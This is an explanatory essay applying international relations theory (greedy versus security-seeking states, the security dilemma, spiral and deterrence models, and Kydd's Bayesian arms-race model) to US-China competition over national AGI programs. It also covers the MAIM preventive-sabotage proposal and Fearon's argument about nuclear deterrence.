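# Greedy and Security-Seeking Rivals: Judging and Answering the Motives Behind a National AGI Program

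## What separates a greedy rival from a security-seeking one?

In international relations theory, a greedy state would expand even if it were already secure. A security-seeking state wants only to be safe in the status quo, though fear may still lead it to arm or attack. Scholars call this underlying motive the state's type. A state knows its own type, but its rivals can only estimate it, and the advice on how to treat it depends on their estimate. The political scientist Charles Glaser writes in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it. If China and Russia are greedy, he argues, the United States should build up its military advantages, make its resolve clear and try to weaken both countries. If they are insecure, "the solution is not so simple", because these measures can deepen the fear that makes such a state dangerous.

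The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". In a national AGI program, a government runs, funds or directs an effort to build such a system for national ends, even if private laboratories do much of the work. In late 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article hostile to the policy, President Trump issued an executive order a year later that compared his own AI initiative to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

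A government watching a rival's AGI program grow must choose between threat and restraint, usually before it knows the rival's type. Restraint may give a greedy state time to reach a commanding position, while a threat may persuade a security-seeking state that it needs the technology more than it had thought. The United States and China each face this choice, and each must guess the other's motives. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column by Andreas Kluth from September 2026, describes two governments that race on because each must assume that the other could cheat on a slowdown. *We're all going to die?*, published the same month by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), notes that China's state security minister had written of serious risks to Chinese infrastructure from American AI.

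### Two motives for the same conduct

Nazi Germany is the clearest example of a greedy state. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Robert Jervis, 2001) cites it as a state willing to risk its own survival for a chance to shape the world according to its values. No guarantee of its existing borders would have satisfied it. China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 illustrates the security-seeking motive in political scientist Stephen Van Evera's account, *Three Types of Spirals*. He writes that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces far from the Yalu river, on its border with North Korea, and that the United States failed to realize this.

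Cases like the Korean one led Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, to drop the usual labels, "status quo" and "expansionist". Scholars call a state a status quo power if it is content with existing borders and has no interest in expansion except where its safety requires it. Such a state may still launch a war, and its neighbors may need to deter it, so the label makes it sound too peaceful. "Expansionist" lumps together states that want more for its own sake and states that want more because they are afraid. Glaser instead used "greedy" and "not-greedy", a pair he conceded was awkward. A security-seeking state is his not-greedy state.

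Glaser also treated greed as a matter of degree. Rivals range from not greedy at all to extremely greedy, and where a rival falls in that range can change which policy is best. Jervis distinguishes aggressors by how much they will do and risk for gain. Almost every state will try to improve its position now and then if doing so takes little sacrifice or risk, but an aggressor will make strenuous and dangerous efforts to do so. Insecurity is a separate scale, so a state can be both greedy and insecure, a combination Glaser thought earlier models had overlooked.

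Even with full information, a state's motive can be hard to identify because one goal may serve another. Jervis's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, appears to have wanted missiles in Cuba partly so that he could press the Western powers over West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he had defensive reasons for caring so much about Berlin, since he wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to shore up the East German regime. Analysts will therefore classify the Soviet Union differently depending on whether they stop at his aim of pressing the West over Berlin or also consider why he had that aim.

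### The security dilemma

Two security-seeking states can still become enemies. John Herz named the reason the security dilemma in 1950, as the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) recounts. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as the situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without endangering others, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies. When Germany began to build its own fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right, but that they often overlooked how vulnerable German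 colonies and trade already were to the British fleet.

No world government exists to enforce promises, so a state cannot escape the problem by declaring peaceful aims. It also cannot bind its future leaders, so a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years. That possibility alone gives a state some reason to arm.

Jervis worked out the logic with two games. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. If the players are two states deciding whether to arm, one state would rank the four outcomes of each game, from best (1) to worst (4), as follows.

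| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 1 | 2 |
| It arms, its rival does not | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| Its rival arms, it does not | 4 | 4 |

The two columns differ only in their top two rows, which roughly captures how the two types differ. A security-seeking state has the Stag Hunt ranking. It will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and it arms only because it fears the bottom row, where it holds back and its rival arms. A greedy state has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking. In a single round it arms whatever it expects its rival to do, and it has reason to hold back only if the game goes on long enough for its rival to retaliate.

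How much trust a security-seeking state needs depends on how much it would lose if it held back and its rival proved greedy. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and then respond. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to supervise its neighbors' internal politics, which alarmed them. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about the same risk. Opponents of a crash program believed that the United States could withstand a Soviet lead. Its advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

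*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar claim about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If that is right, the bottom row is about as bad as it can be, and even a state with no greed would want to be nearly certain about its rival before holding back. If a lead in AI turns out to be smaller or easier to recover from, the dilemma is less severe. How security-seeking states behave therefore depends a good deal on how large and lasting a lead would be, and not only on motives.

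Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in relative power or their own exacting standards of safety prevent that bargain. Nothing a reasonable rival could do would reassure some insecure states. He argues that conciliating such a state would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

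### The spiral and deterrence models

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two accounts of how rivalries turn into wars. In both, the defender, meaning the state that must decide how to treat its rival, wrongly expects its policy to make the rival behave better. The accounts differ on which policy fails in this way.

The spiral model applies to a security-seeking rival that fears the defender. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on the chapter, describes how the conflict escalates. The defender punishes or threatens the rival, which becomes frightened or angry and widens its aims or grows readier to use force. The defender concludes that its first punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor differences can go on like this until they fight. The defender misses its own part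 in this because it thinks circumstances forced it to act and assumes the rival knows this, so it mistakes the hostility it provoked for malice. The model's remedy is conciliation, since a concession lowers the rival's fear.

States that seek only security can fuel competition between them even when neither misreads the other. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser's 1997 article on Jervis, describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Van Evera calls a spiral a tragedy when a state knows that its arms will alarm others but sees no other way to be safe, and a blunder when it misjudges the other side's interests or how that side will respond to a threat. Better intelligence about the rival might prevent a blunder, but it helps much less with a tragedy.

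The deterrence model applies to a greedy rival. Glaser lists what an analyst who adopts it has to assume:

- The rival is highly expansionist.
- The two sides have few interests in common.
- The rival understands that the defender is not greedy.
- The rival takes concessions as weakness.
- A retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on all the others.

On this account, appeasement leads to war. The defender makes concessions to satisfy the rival, but the rival concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the defender finally stands firm, the rival mistakes the warning for a bluff and goes too far. Glaser warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which barely addresses any of the five points. Someone can believe that threats of retaliation sometimes prevent attacks without believing that every rival is greedy or that every concession invites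 another demand.

The third assumption on Glaser's list explains most of why the same threat helps under one model and harms under the other. Suppose a defender threatens to harm a rival unless it halts its AGI program. A greedy rival that already takes the defender to be peaceful learns only that the defender is resolute. Continuing becomes less attractive and stopping is as safe as before, so the threat gives the rival more reason to stop. A security-seeking rival that was unsure of the defender's aims also finds continuing less attractive, but it now has more reason to fear that the defender will exploit its weakness if it stops. If the threat makes stopping less attractive by a larger amount than it does continuing, the rival speeds up. An offer to slow the defender's own program reassures a rival that feared the defender, but a rival that never feared the defender looks for another explanation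 and may conclude that the defender is weak.

The handout adds two complications that bear on AGI. First, some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors. Its example is Germany under Wilhelm II, which it describes as forgetting each act of aggression once it was over. Conciliating such a state may be safer, because it does not know its demands are unjust and so will not see a concession as proof that the defender has caved in. Second, concessions are more dangerous when the gains are cumulative, so that each makes the next easier to take. A lead in AI would be an extreme case if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation.

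It has proved hard to settle which model fits a given rivalry, even long afterwards. Cold War planners mostly did not try. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, writes that they presumed Soviet motives and estimated intent from capabilities and worst-case scenarios, a habit that favors the deterrence model before any evidence about motive comes in. Jervis himself eventually argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War, which surprised the historian Francis Gavin, as he writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. The causes of the war that broke out in 1914 are still disputed. Glaser points out that proof that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked the war would not refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity was not what made Germany want the war.

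### Deterring an act and attacking a capability

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal for using threats to deal with a rival's AGI program. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first without being destroyed in return. They describe a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with "preventive sabotage", ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on data centers. They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control of it, which puts every other state at its mercy, and that rivals will accept neither outcome. Because sabotage is fairly easy and protection against it is slow and expensive, they conclude that a state making such a bid should expect someone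 to disable its project before completion.

The three say that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between AI superpowers. To maintain the standoff, they recommend that rivals spell out in advance which steps count as escalation, build large data centers away from cities, and open their projects to inspection, so that nobody attacks facilities that merely serve consumers. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect it to give states that want more capable AI a reason to accept verification. Other strategists dispute whether the scheme would hold.

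The phrase "preventive sabotage" joins deterrence and prevention, which theorists usually separate. Deterrence threatens harm if a state takes a particular action. Under MAD, a state may keep its missiles and remain unharmed so long as it does not launch them, and the policy succeeds if nobody ever carries out the threat. The threat therefore needs what theorists call assurance, a promise that a state that complies will not be harmed. A preventive attacker strikes because of what its rival will be able to do later, so good behavior in the meantime does not protect the target. In *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, Fuerst (2010) reports that a commitment problem is a widely accepted cause of such wars, because a rising state cannot credibly promise that it will not use its new power to demand changes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases from the nuclear era in which the proposed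 attack was not a response to anything the target had done with its weapons: Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s over crippling China's nuclear program.

MAIM falls between the two because it would punish a state for building a capability. For the threat to deter, the rival has to know where acceptable AI work ends and a bid for dominance begins, and believe that it will be left alone if it stays on the acceptable side. Otherwise it will expect sabotage whatever it does, and the threat gives it no reason to stop. The proposal relies on inspections for much of this assurance, since they would let a state show that it had stayed within the limit and let its rivals check before they acted.

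Motive plays little part in the argument for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues write that competition between states arises "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to protect national interests, and they expect states to sabotage a dangerous project whatever its owner intends. They also expect fear of falling behind to tempt states into starting such projects. On these premises, a state could start one purely for security, and another could sabotage it for the same reason.

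## How does the right reply depend on the rival's type?

The spiral model deals with a rival that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model with one that is greedy but secure. In his 1992 article, Glaser pointed out that a greedy state can be either secure or insecure, and so can a state that is not greedy. The two models therefore cover only two of the four possible cases.

### Four kinds of rival

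| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Not greedy | Has no motive to attack. The defender should avoid frightening it. | The spiral model's rival. The defender should reassure it. |
| Greedy | The deterrence model's rival. The defender should compete and make its resolve clear. | Missing from both models. The defender should deter it without adding to its fear. |

A secure state that is not greedy gains nothing from attacking, so the defender mainly needs to keep it secure. An insecure state without greed is more dangerous. Glaser notes that insecure states compromise less in political disputes, use more confrontational tactics in crises and have more reason to attack a rival before it grows stronger. Such a state might sabotage another country's AGI program even if it wanted nothing else from that country. Reassuring it usually means forgoing offensive military doctrines.

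Against a secure greedy state, the deterrence model's advice holds, and competition does little political harm. An insecure greedy state is harder to answer because it would expand even if nobody threatened it, and it is also afraid. Conciliation would calm its fear but might convince it that the defender will not fight. An offensive build-up would show the defender's resolve but give the rival a defensive motive for war as well as a greedy one. The defender therefore needs measures that make expansion fail without making the rival's own territory less safe, and purely defensive forces come closest to doing this. Glaser notes that a defender who adopts a purely defensive strategy, even unilaterally, gets most of the features of a cooperative policy. Applied to AI, his reasoning favors guarding one's own laboratories against theft and sabotage over preparing to disable the rival's.

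Greed and fear can also both arise when a government is bad at examining its own policies. Such a government may justify expansion as self-defense and come to believe the justification. It may also provoke other states into allying against it, fail to see that its own conduct caused this, and conclude that enemies surround it. Glaser cites Jack Snyder's work on overexpanding empires and a study of Japan under Tojo, its prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. A defender cannot judge such a state's motives by whether its fear is sincere, because sincere fear may still be a product of greed.

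The four boxes leave out some things that matter for policy. Glaser concedes that he treats insecurity as a single quantity, although a minor threat to a vital interest and a major threat to a secondary one may call for quite different replies. China might worry a little that American AI could expose its nuclear submarines and a great deal that it will lose export markets, and reassuring it would take different steps in each case. Glaser also limits his advice about cooperation to its political effects, which are how it changes the rival's aims and its view of the defender. A defender may still do better to compete if the military benefits of competing outweigh the political benefits of cooperating. If the rival's misperceptions are so severe that war is unavoidable, preparing to fight takes priority.

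To make either type of rival change course, which strategists call compellence, a defender may deliberately increase the rival's insecurity and promise to relieve it once the rival complies. MAIM would work this way against a state already making a bid for dominance, because the threat of sabotage has to frighten the state into stopping. An insecure state's compliance then depends on whether it believes the promise of relief.

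### Offense that a state needs and offense that it does not

A defender cannot always do without offensive forces. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser lists reasons why a state that wants only security might buy them:

- Offense may have a great advantage over defense.
- The state may have promised to protect distant allies.
- It may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war.
- The threat of a counteroffensive may help to deter an attack.

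Glaser calls offense necessary if the defender cannot meet its security needs without it, and optional if it can. Necessary offense still frightens the rival, but it is weak evidence about the defender's motives, because a peaceful state in the same position would have bought the same weapons. A rival is more likely to infer bad intentions from optional offense, although the defender may only want something to trade away in arms control talks, or its domestic politics may have produced the weapons. The rival can work out from military analysis alone that a weapon was unnecessary, but it has to understand the defender's politics to recognize a bargaining chip. Glaser therefore expects even a rival with excellent analysts to be more suspicious of optional offense.

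Analysts often disagree about whether a rival is greedy or security-seeking. If Germany before 1914 wanted only to protect its borders, a largely defensive strategy might have been enough, but Snyder thought its best option might have included a limited offensive in the east. Americans in the 1970s disagreed in the same way about Soviet counterforce missiles, which could destroy American missiles in their silos.

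The distinction also applies to AGI, but there it depends on how much a lead would matter. If a lead in superintelligence would be decisive, even a state that wanted only safety would need a national program, so having one would reveal almost nothing about its motives. If a lead would bring only modest military gains, a crash program would be harder to explain by fear. The government might still want AGI for economic growth, however, an innocent motive that seldom explains a missile designed to destroy silos. The means of sabotage are hard to interpret for the same reason. A government that believes a lead would be decisive will consider its ability to disable foreign data centers necessary, while a rival that does not share that belief will see it as optional and offensive.

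### Factions inside the rival

In Jervis's models, the defender's conduct affects the rival's policy by changing its leaders' minds. Glaser proposed that the defender's conduct can also shift the balance of power inside the rival's government. Suppose hard-liners there describe the defender as a menace, while moderates think their country can live with it. A hostile move strengthens the hard-liners' argument and a cooperative one helps the moderates, even if nobody in either camp changes their mind.

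Moderates in the rival state can sometimes survive a hostile move by the defender if they blame it on their own country's earlier build-up. Glaser doubts they can do this for long unless the defender soon reciprocates their country's restraint. Scholars have debated whether the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in this position. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista raised the possibility that the Eisenhower administration helped defeat Khrushchev's disarmament initiatives, while the historian William Taubman argued that American policy was correct given how belligerent Khrushchev was.

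Glaser finds the same process in Washington. American plans for counterforce attacks predated the Soviet build-up of the 1970s and had influential supporters in the military. On one reading, the Soviet missiles mattered because they strengthened those supporters' case. As the Cold War ended, the Reagan and Bush administrations may have learned that cooperation worked. But he argues that even if they had still preferred intense competition, shifts in public opinion would have weakened their case for it and helped moderates.

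A defender can deliberately try to influence who shapes policy in the rival state. Snyder suggested that talks on conventional arms control could increase the role of civilians in Soviet defense policy, which might help because militaries tend to favor offensive strategies. By the same reasoning, each government in an AI rivalry has reason to ask who in the other capital would benefit from a threat. If the United States warned that it might sabotage Chinese data centers, it would help officials in Beijing who wanted a larger and more secret program, and a similar Chinese warning would help advocates of a crash program in Washington.

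Domestic politics can also distort a government's view of the threat. A navy or ministry may have a stake in the answer to a question it advises on. Glaser cites the faulty analysis behind Admiral Tirpitz's case for a German fleet to rival Britain's. He also cites the debate over MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. American advocates of MIRVs exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology, and the Soviets came to see the American missiles as a growing threat. Some historians think that scholars have overstated the role of poor evaluation in the German case and that Germany had strong strategic reasons for its policies.

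It is harder to know how to treat a rival after its hard-liners win if its government is bad at judging threats. Competition might be right against a hard-line government that sees its surroundings clearly. But in discussing a possible return of hard-liners in Russia, Glaser warned that a shift to competitive policies was likely to backfire if the government judged threats poorly, since it would not recognize its own part in provoking the shift.

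### When a security-seeking state should compete

*Rational Theory of International Politics* (Glaser, 2010) extends the argument to everything a rational state should weigh when choosing between competition and cooperation. These factors are the state's own motives (security or greed), the material conditions that determine what military capabilities it can build, and its information, above all what it knows about its rival's motives.

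The most familiar material condition is power, the resources a state can turn into military forces. Glaser thinks considering power alone is a serious mistake, because defending may be much easier or harder than attacking. He defines the offense-defense balance as the relative cost of getting the same protection from offensive and defensive strategies. If fortifications provide the same safety for less money than an army able to invade, defense has the advantage and a weak state can hold off a strong one. Oceans and nuclear weapons both favor defense.

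A second material condition is offense-defense differentiation, or distinguishability, which is how well an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A state can protect itself without alarming others if the difference is visible. Otherwise, its preparations to defend look like preparations to attack, and the security dilemma is worst when attacking is also easy.

A state uses information about a rival's motives to judge how risky cooperation is. Writing about the book in his university's magazine, GW Research (2011), Glaser contrasted Iran's nuclear program with Britain's arsenal. Britain has far more weapons, but Washington is confident that it is a security-seeking state and worries that Iran is not. Similarly, Cold War hawks wanted to out-build the Soviet Union because they thought it was bent on changing the status quo, while doves wanted to calm it because they thought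 it was mostly afraid. Glaser saw a similar American debate developing over China.

A state that wants only security does better to cooperate when defense has the advantage and the rival is probably not greedy, because cooperating risks little and the rival is likely to reciprocate. The state may have to compete when offense has the advantage, offensive and defensive forces look alike, and the rival is probably greedy. In some conditions, war can even be its best option. Most rivalries lie between these extremes, and the state has to weigh the conditions against each other.

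Arms control can help even where offense and defense look alike, if verification is good enough. Each side is then more confident that the other is not about to start a build-up, so it does not have to build first for fear of falling behind. But Glaser noted in 1992 that agreements become harder to reach as the advantage of offense grows, because cheating does more damage. He suggested that states could reduce this risk by letting each other deploy extra defensive systems.

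A rival's type can also change what a security-seeking state wants. Without a greedy rival, the state has Stag Hunt preferences, and its best outcome is that neither side arms. Glaser observed in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that facing a greedy rival makes expansion or a military lead useful to it as protection. Its preferences then become those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where arming alone is best. Some of his colleagues in game theory objected that a player's payoffs should not vary with the opponent, and he agreed that a proper treatment would need a game with several periods. His main point still holds. Two security-seeking states, each convinced that the other is greedy, would both race for a lead as greedy states would.

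An arms race is therefore not always a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser judges a build-up by whether it was the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's situation required arming, not racing would have been more dangerous. He argues that Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War, Japan's naval race with the United States in the 1930s and the American decision to build MIRVs in the 1970s each left the state less secure than an available alternative would have. Fearon warns against the same error with AGI, which is choosing to compete when circumstances do not require it.

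### Would AGI favor the attacker?

Glaser judged in 2011 that the United States and China could both protect their vital interests during and after China's rise, thanks to the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons. He thought Taiwan was the most dangerous exception, since China gives top priority to unification and sees American protection of the island as a threat to its vital interests. James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, considers whether AGI would overturn this fairly reassuring picture. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania.

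Fearon argues that AGI would not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. A state that could still do this after a surprise attack has a secure second strike, and invading it becomes nearly unthinkable. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the American population. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet this has given it no noticeable ability to make the regime stop its weapons program. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

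AGI could change this only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and Fearon thinks both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right with no chance to rehearse them. The opponent could add decoys and randomize its movements so that no intelligence could predict them. A cyberattack on its command systems would probably have only temporary effects, so physical attacks would have to follow. The opponent could also isolate those systems from outside networks beforehand.

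Defense faces similar problems. An attacker can overwhelm interceptors with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in. Russian concern about American missile defense appears to have already contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that interceptors could not stop.

Fearon allows one exception, which is highly effective mind control that one side acquires and uses first. But he objects to basing the argument on such possibilities. If AGI could do anything that physics permits, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

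He is more tentative about conventional war, but guesses that defense would benefit, because better targeting increases firepower and attackers still have to cross open ground. If both sides could penetrate each other's military networks, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work, which might mildly discourage starting one. A one-sided ability to disable an opponent's communications and sensors would help an attacker, at least for a time. He accepts that a state bent on changing the status quo could use an early lead to seize territory in some places, giving the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

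If Fearon is right, a greedy state has less to gain from AGI than many people suppose. It could not conquer a nuclear rival or dictate to it, because the rival could answer threats over vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. Its gains would come from states without nuclear weapons and from contested territory that matters more to it than to a nuclear power.

A security-seeking state with a secure nuclear arsenal would also have less to fear. If it held back while a greedy rival pressed ahead, it would be worse off but would survive, so it could wait for better evidence about the rival and accept imperfect inspections. It would also have less reason for sabotage. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would still be exposed. The United States has allies to protect as well as its own territory, so a Chinese lead might worry Washington even if no American city were in greater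 danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues hold the opposing view, that a lead would be decisive. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, whom Fearon quotes, count "the sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons" among five hard security problems that AGI might create. The disagreement is partly about speed. Most of Fearon's countermeasures, such as decoys, isolated command systems and relocated submarines, take time to put in place, and he admits that how quickly a threatened state adapts would depend on its politics and organizations. His argument is stronger if AGI spreads through armies over years than if one state gains a very large advantage within months, before its rivals have changed their forces.

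The size of the advantage from leading also affects how much a rival's type matters. If a lead were decisive, both types would race, the greedy state to win and the security-seeking state to avoid losing, so their racing would reveal little about their motives. Those motives would matter a great deal once one of them had won. If a lead is less important, a security-seeking state has more freedom to hold back, and the two types are more likely to behave differently during the race.

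Governments will act on what they believe about AGI, even if Fearon is right and they are wrong. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that leaders' expectations about the technology matter more for stability than how close it really is. Miles Brundage warns in his chapter that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Van Evera, writing about offense-defense theory in general, thought the illusion that attack has the advantage was a more urgent problem than the actual balance, and said its roots were obscure. Mueller also cautions against assuming that fear must lead to attack. Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies go first and copy what succeeds, and so have no interest in sabotaging American work.

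A national AGI program may be easier to attack than a country. In Glaser's terms, the case for MAIM assumes that offense has the advantage against data centers. A state could then be safe from invasion and still fear for its program. That fear would be modest if losing the program only put the state a few years behind in a useful technology, but acute if its government believed AGI would give a decisive advantage.

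The other material condition, distinguishability, looks unfavorable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled and so alike that verifying limits would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on technical standards that would make military systems recognizable.

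### Greedy states, reckless states and other objections

Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, objected in 1996 that these theories pay too little attention to greedy states. As Glaser summarizes him, he held that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists, because the threat is real and others are right to arm. Glaser replied that a greedy state can also be insecure, so it may react to threats as the spiral model predicts. He added that states are seldom certain which rivals are greedy, so two states that want only security can alarm each other while a real aggressor is active elsewhere. Glaser's 2010 book also partly answers Schweller by making greed one of the variables that determine strategy.

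In 2011 the journal *Security Studies* published a set of responses to that book. Copeland (2011) praised it as an extension of Glaser's earlier work but offered arguments, also based on the assumption of rationality, that might limit the theory's generality and usefulness. Schweller contributed *Rational Theory for a Bygone Era*, and Fearon's title, *Two States, Two Types, Two Actions*, fairly describes the theory's simplest form. In AI policy, governments can do more than race or hold back. They can also slow down, inspect, share technology, harden their laboratories or secretly prepare sabotage. Some of these actions mix competition with cooperation, as the reply to an insecure greedy state must.

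The most sweeping criticism in the exchange came from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who believes that great powers compete for power because they can never be sure of one another. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, rejects two of Glaser's foundations. He does not find the offense-defense balance a useful concept, and he does not think states can signal their intentions in meaningful ways. He also argues that the theory would be a poor guide even if these foundations were sound.

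Mearsheimer objects that Glaser describes what rational states should do in a world where, by Glaser's own account, great powers have often behaved recklessly. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that ended in their own destruction. Glaser doesn't explain how such states would come to act rationally, and the first government to follow his advice would be surrounded by others that had not. Mearsheimer thinks that government would often have to behave aggressively to stay safe, because deterrence works less well against reckless states and allies may arrive late or not at all. He argues that the safest course is to be much stronger than everyone else, and that a rational state should treat preventive war as a serious option against a rising power that might one day foolishly seek hegemony. He admits that this would make the reckless states feel more threatened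 and might provoke them.

Glaser partly answers this. He grants that the assumption of rationality is inaccurate but defends it as a way to isolate the effects of the international system. His 1992 article also covers governments that misjudge threats. It sometimes reaches the opposite conclusion to Mearsheimer's, because pressure on such a government may confirm its fears. Glaser rejects assuming the worst about a rival's motives as a general rule because he thinks it makes policies too competitive.

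Offense-defense theory is harder to defend on historical evidence. Glaser himself reported that Fearon, in a 1995 paper, found that the frequency of war over broad periods went against the theory's standard predictions. If Fearon is right, evidence that AGI favors defense would not by itself be good evidence that war is less likely.

Mearsheimer's advice runs into a problem when the rival has nuclear weapons. He assumes that being much stronger makes a state much safer. Fearon argues that extra strength adds little to the safety of a state that already has a secure second strike, and that a preventive war against a nuclear power could end in the destruction it was meant to avoid. Secret sabotage looks less dangerous than war, so it may tempt a government that accepts Mearsheimer's reasoning about rising powers but would never bomb one. But the target may judge threats badly, and it would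 have to decide how to respond while unsure how much of its program the saboteur could still reach.

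## When should a rival's build-up raise suspicion?

Glaser's advice depends on an estimate of the rival's type, and a government often has little to base that estimate on except the rival's actions, including any arms build-up. Scholars often attributed the suspicion that follows a build-up to psychological bias, such as the habit of mistaking a rival's fear for malice. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) concluded that governments free of this bias would also grow more suspicious, and he built a model of an arms race to work out when.

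### The players and their moves

Kydd's game has two states, each of which is either greedy or security-seeking. Each knows its own type and, from public information alone, how likely the other is to be greedy. Each then receives a private message about the other's type, which is right more often than wrong. Kydd interprets this message as the result of the state's own intelligence gathering. A state is fearful if its message indicates that the other is greedy and trusting if it indicates that the other is security-seeking. Neither state can see or influence the message the other receives.

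There are therefore four types: greedy and fearful, greedy and trusting, security-seeking and fearful, and security-seeking and trusting. Kydd compares them to Glaser's four kinds of rival, but where Glaser refers to insecurity, Kydd means specifically a belief that the other side is probably greedy.

In the first round, each state may build arms and may attack. If neither attacks, each sees whether the other built and revises its estimate of the other's motives. In the second round, each may attack but cannot build, because there is no later war in which new arms would be useful. Kydd also assumes that striking first gives an advantage. Without that advantage, two security-seeking states would have no reason to fight, since each could safely wait to see whether the other attacked.

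Game theorists solve such a game by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would want to abandon alone, given what it believes. In Kydd's spiral equilibrium, every type of state builds except trusting security seekers. Greedy states build whether they are fearful or trusting, and fearful security seekers build because they think their rival is probably greedy.

### What building reveals

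Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, tells an observer how much to learn from a build-up. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy. Greedy states always build, and security seekers build 60 percent of the time. Of 100 such rivals, 30 would be greedy and all 30 would build. Of the 70 security seekers, 42 would build and 28 would refrain. An observer who sees a build-up therefore faces one of 72 builders, 30 of whom are greedy:

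0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.42

Its estimate rises from 30 to about 42 percent. If the rival refrains, the estimate falls to zero, because no greedy state refrains.

The observer is right to become more suspicious, because greedy states build more often than security-seeking ones do. This holds even after it allows for frightened states that build for defensive reasons. Repeating the calculation with other shares shows that the size of the increase depends on how common building is among security seekers.

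| Share of security seekers that build | Estimate after the rival builds | Estimate after the rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 68% | 0% |
| 60% | 42% | 0% |
| All | 30% | No rival refrains |

In the bottom row, every type builds, so an observer learns nothing from a build-up. Glaser's necessary offense is one example, and an AGI program that every government in the same position would start is another. Once an observer has decided which activities count as building, the table applies to American estimates of China's motives and to Chinese estimates of America's.

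Bayes' rule also provides a check on bias. In the example, the observer has a 72 percent chance of seeing a build-up and raising its estimate to 42 percent, and a 28 percent chance of seeing restraint and lowering it to zero. These average out to 30 percent, the starting estimate. A rational observer can't expect to become more suspicious on average. A government that grows more suspicious both when its rival builds and when its rival holds back, because it takes restraint for a trick, is not learning from the evidence.

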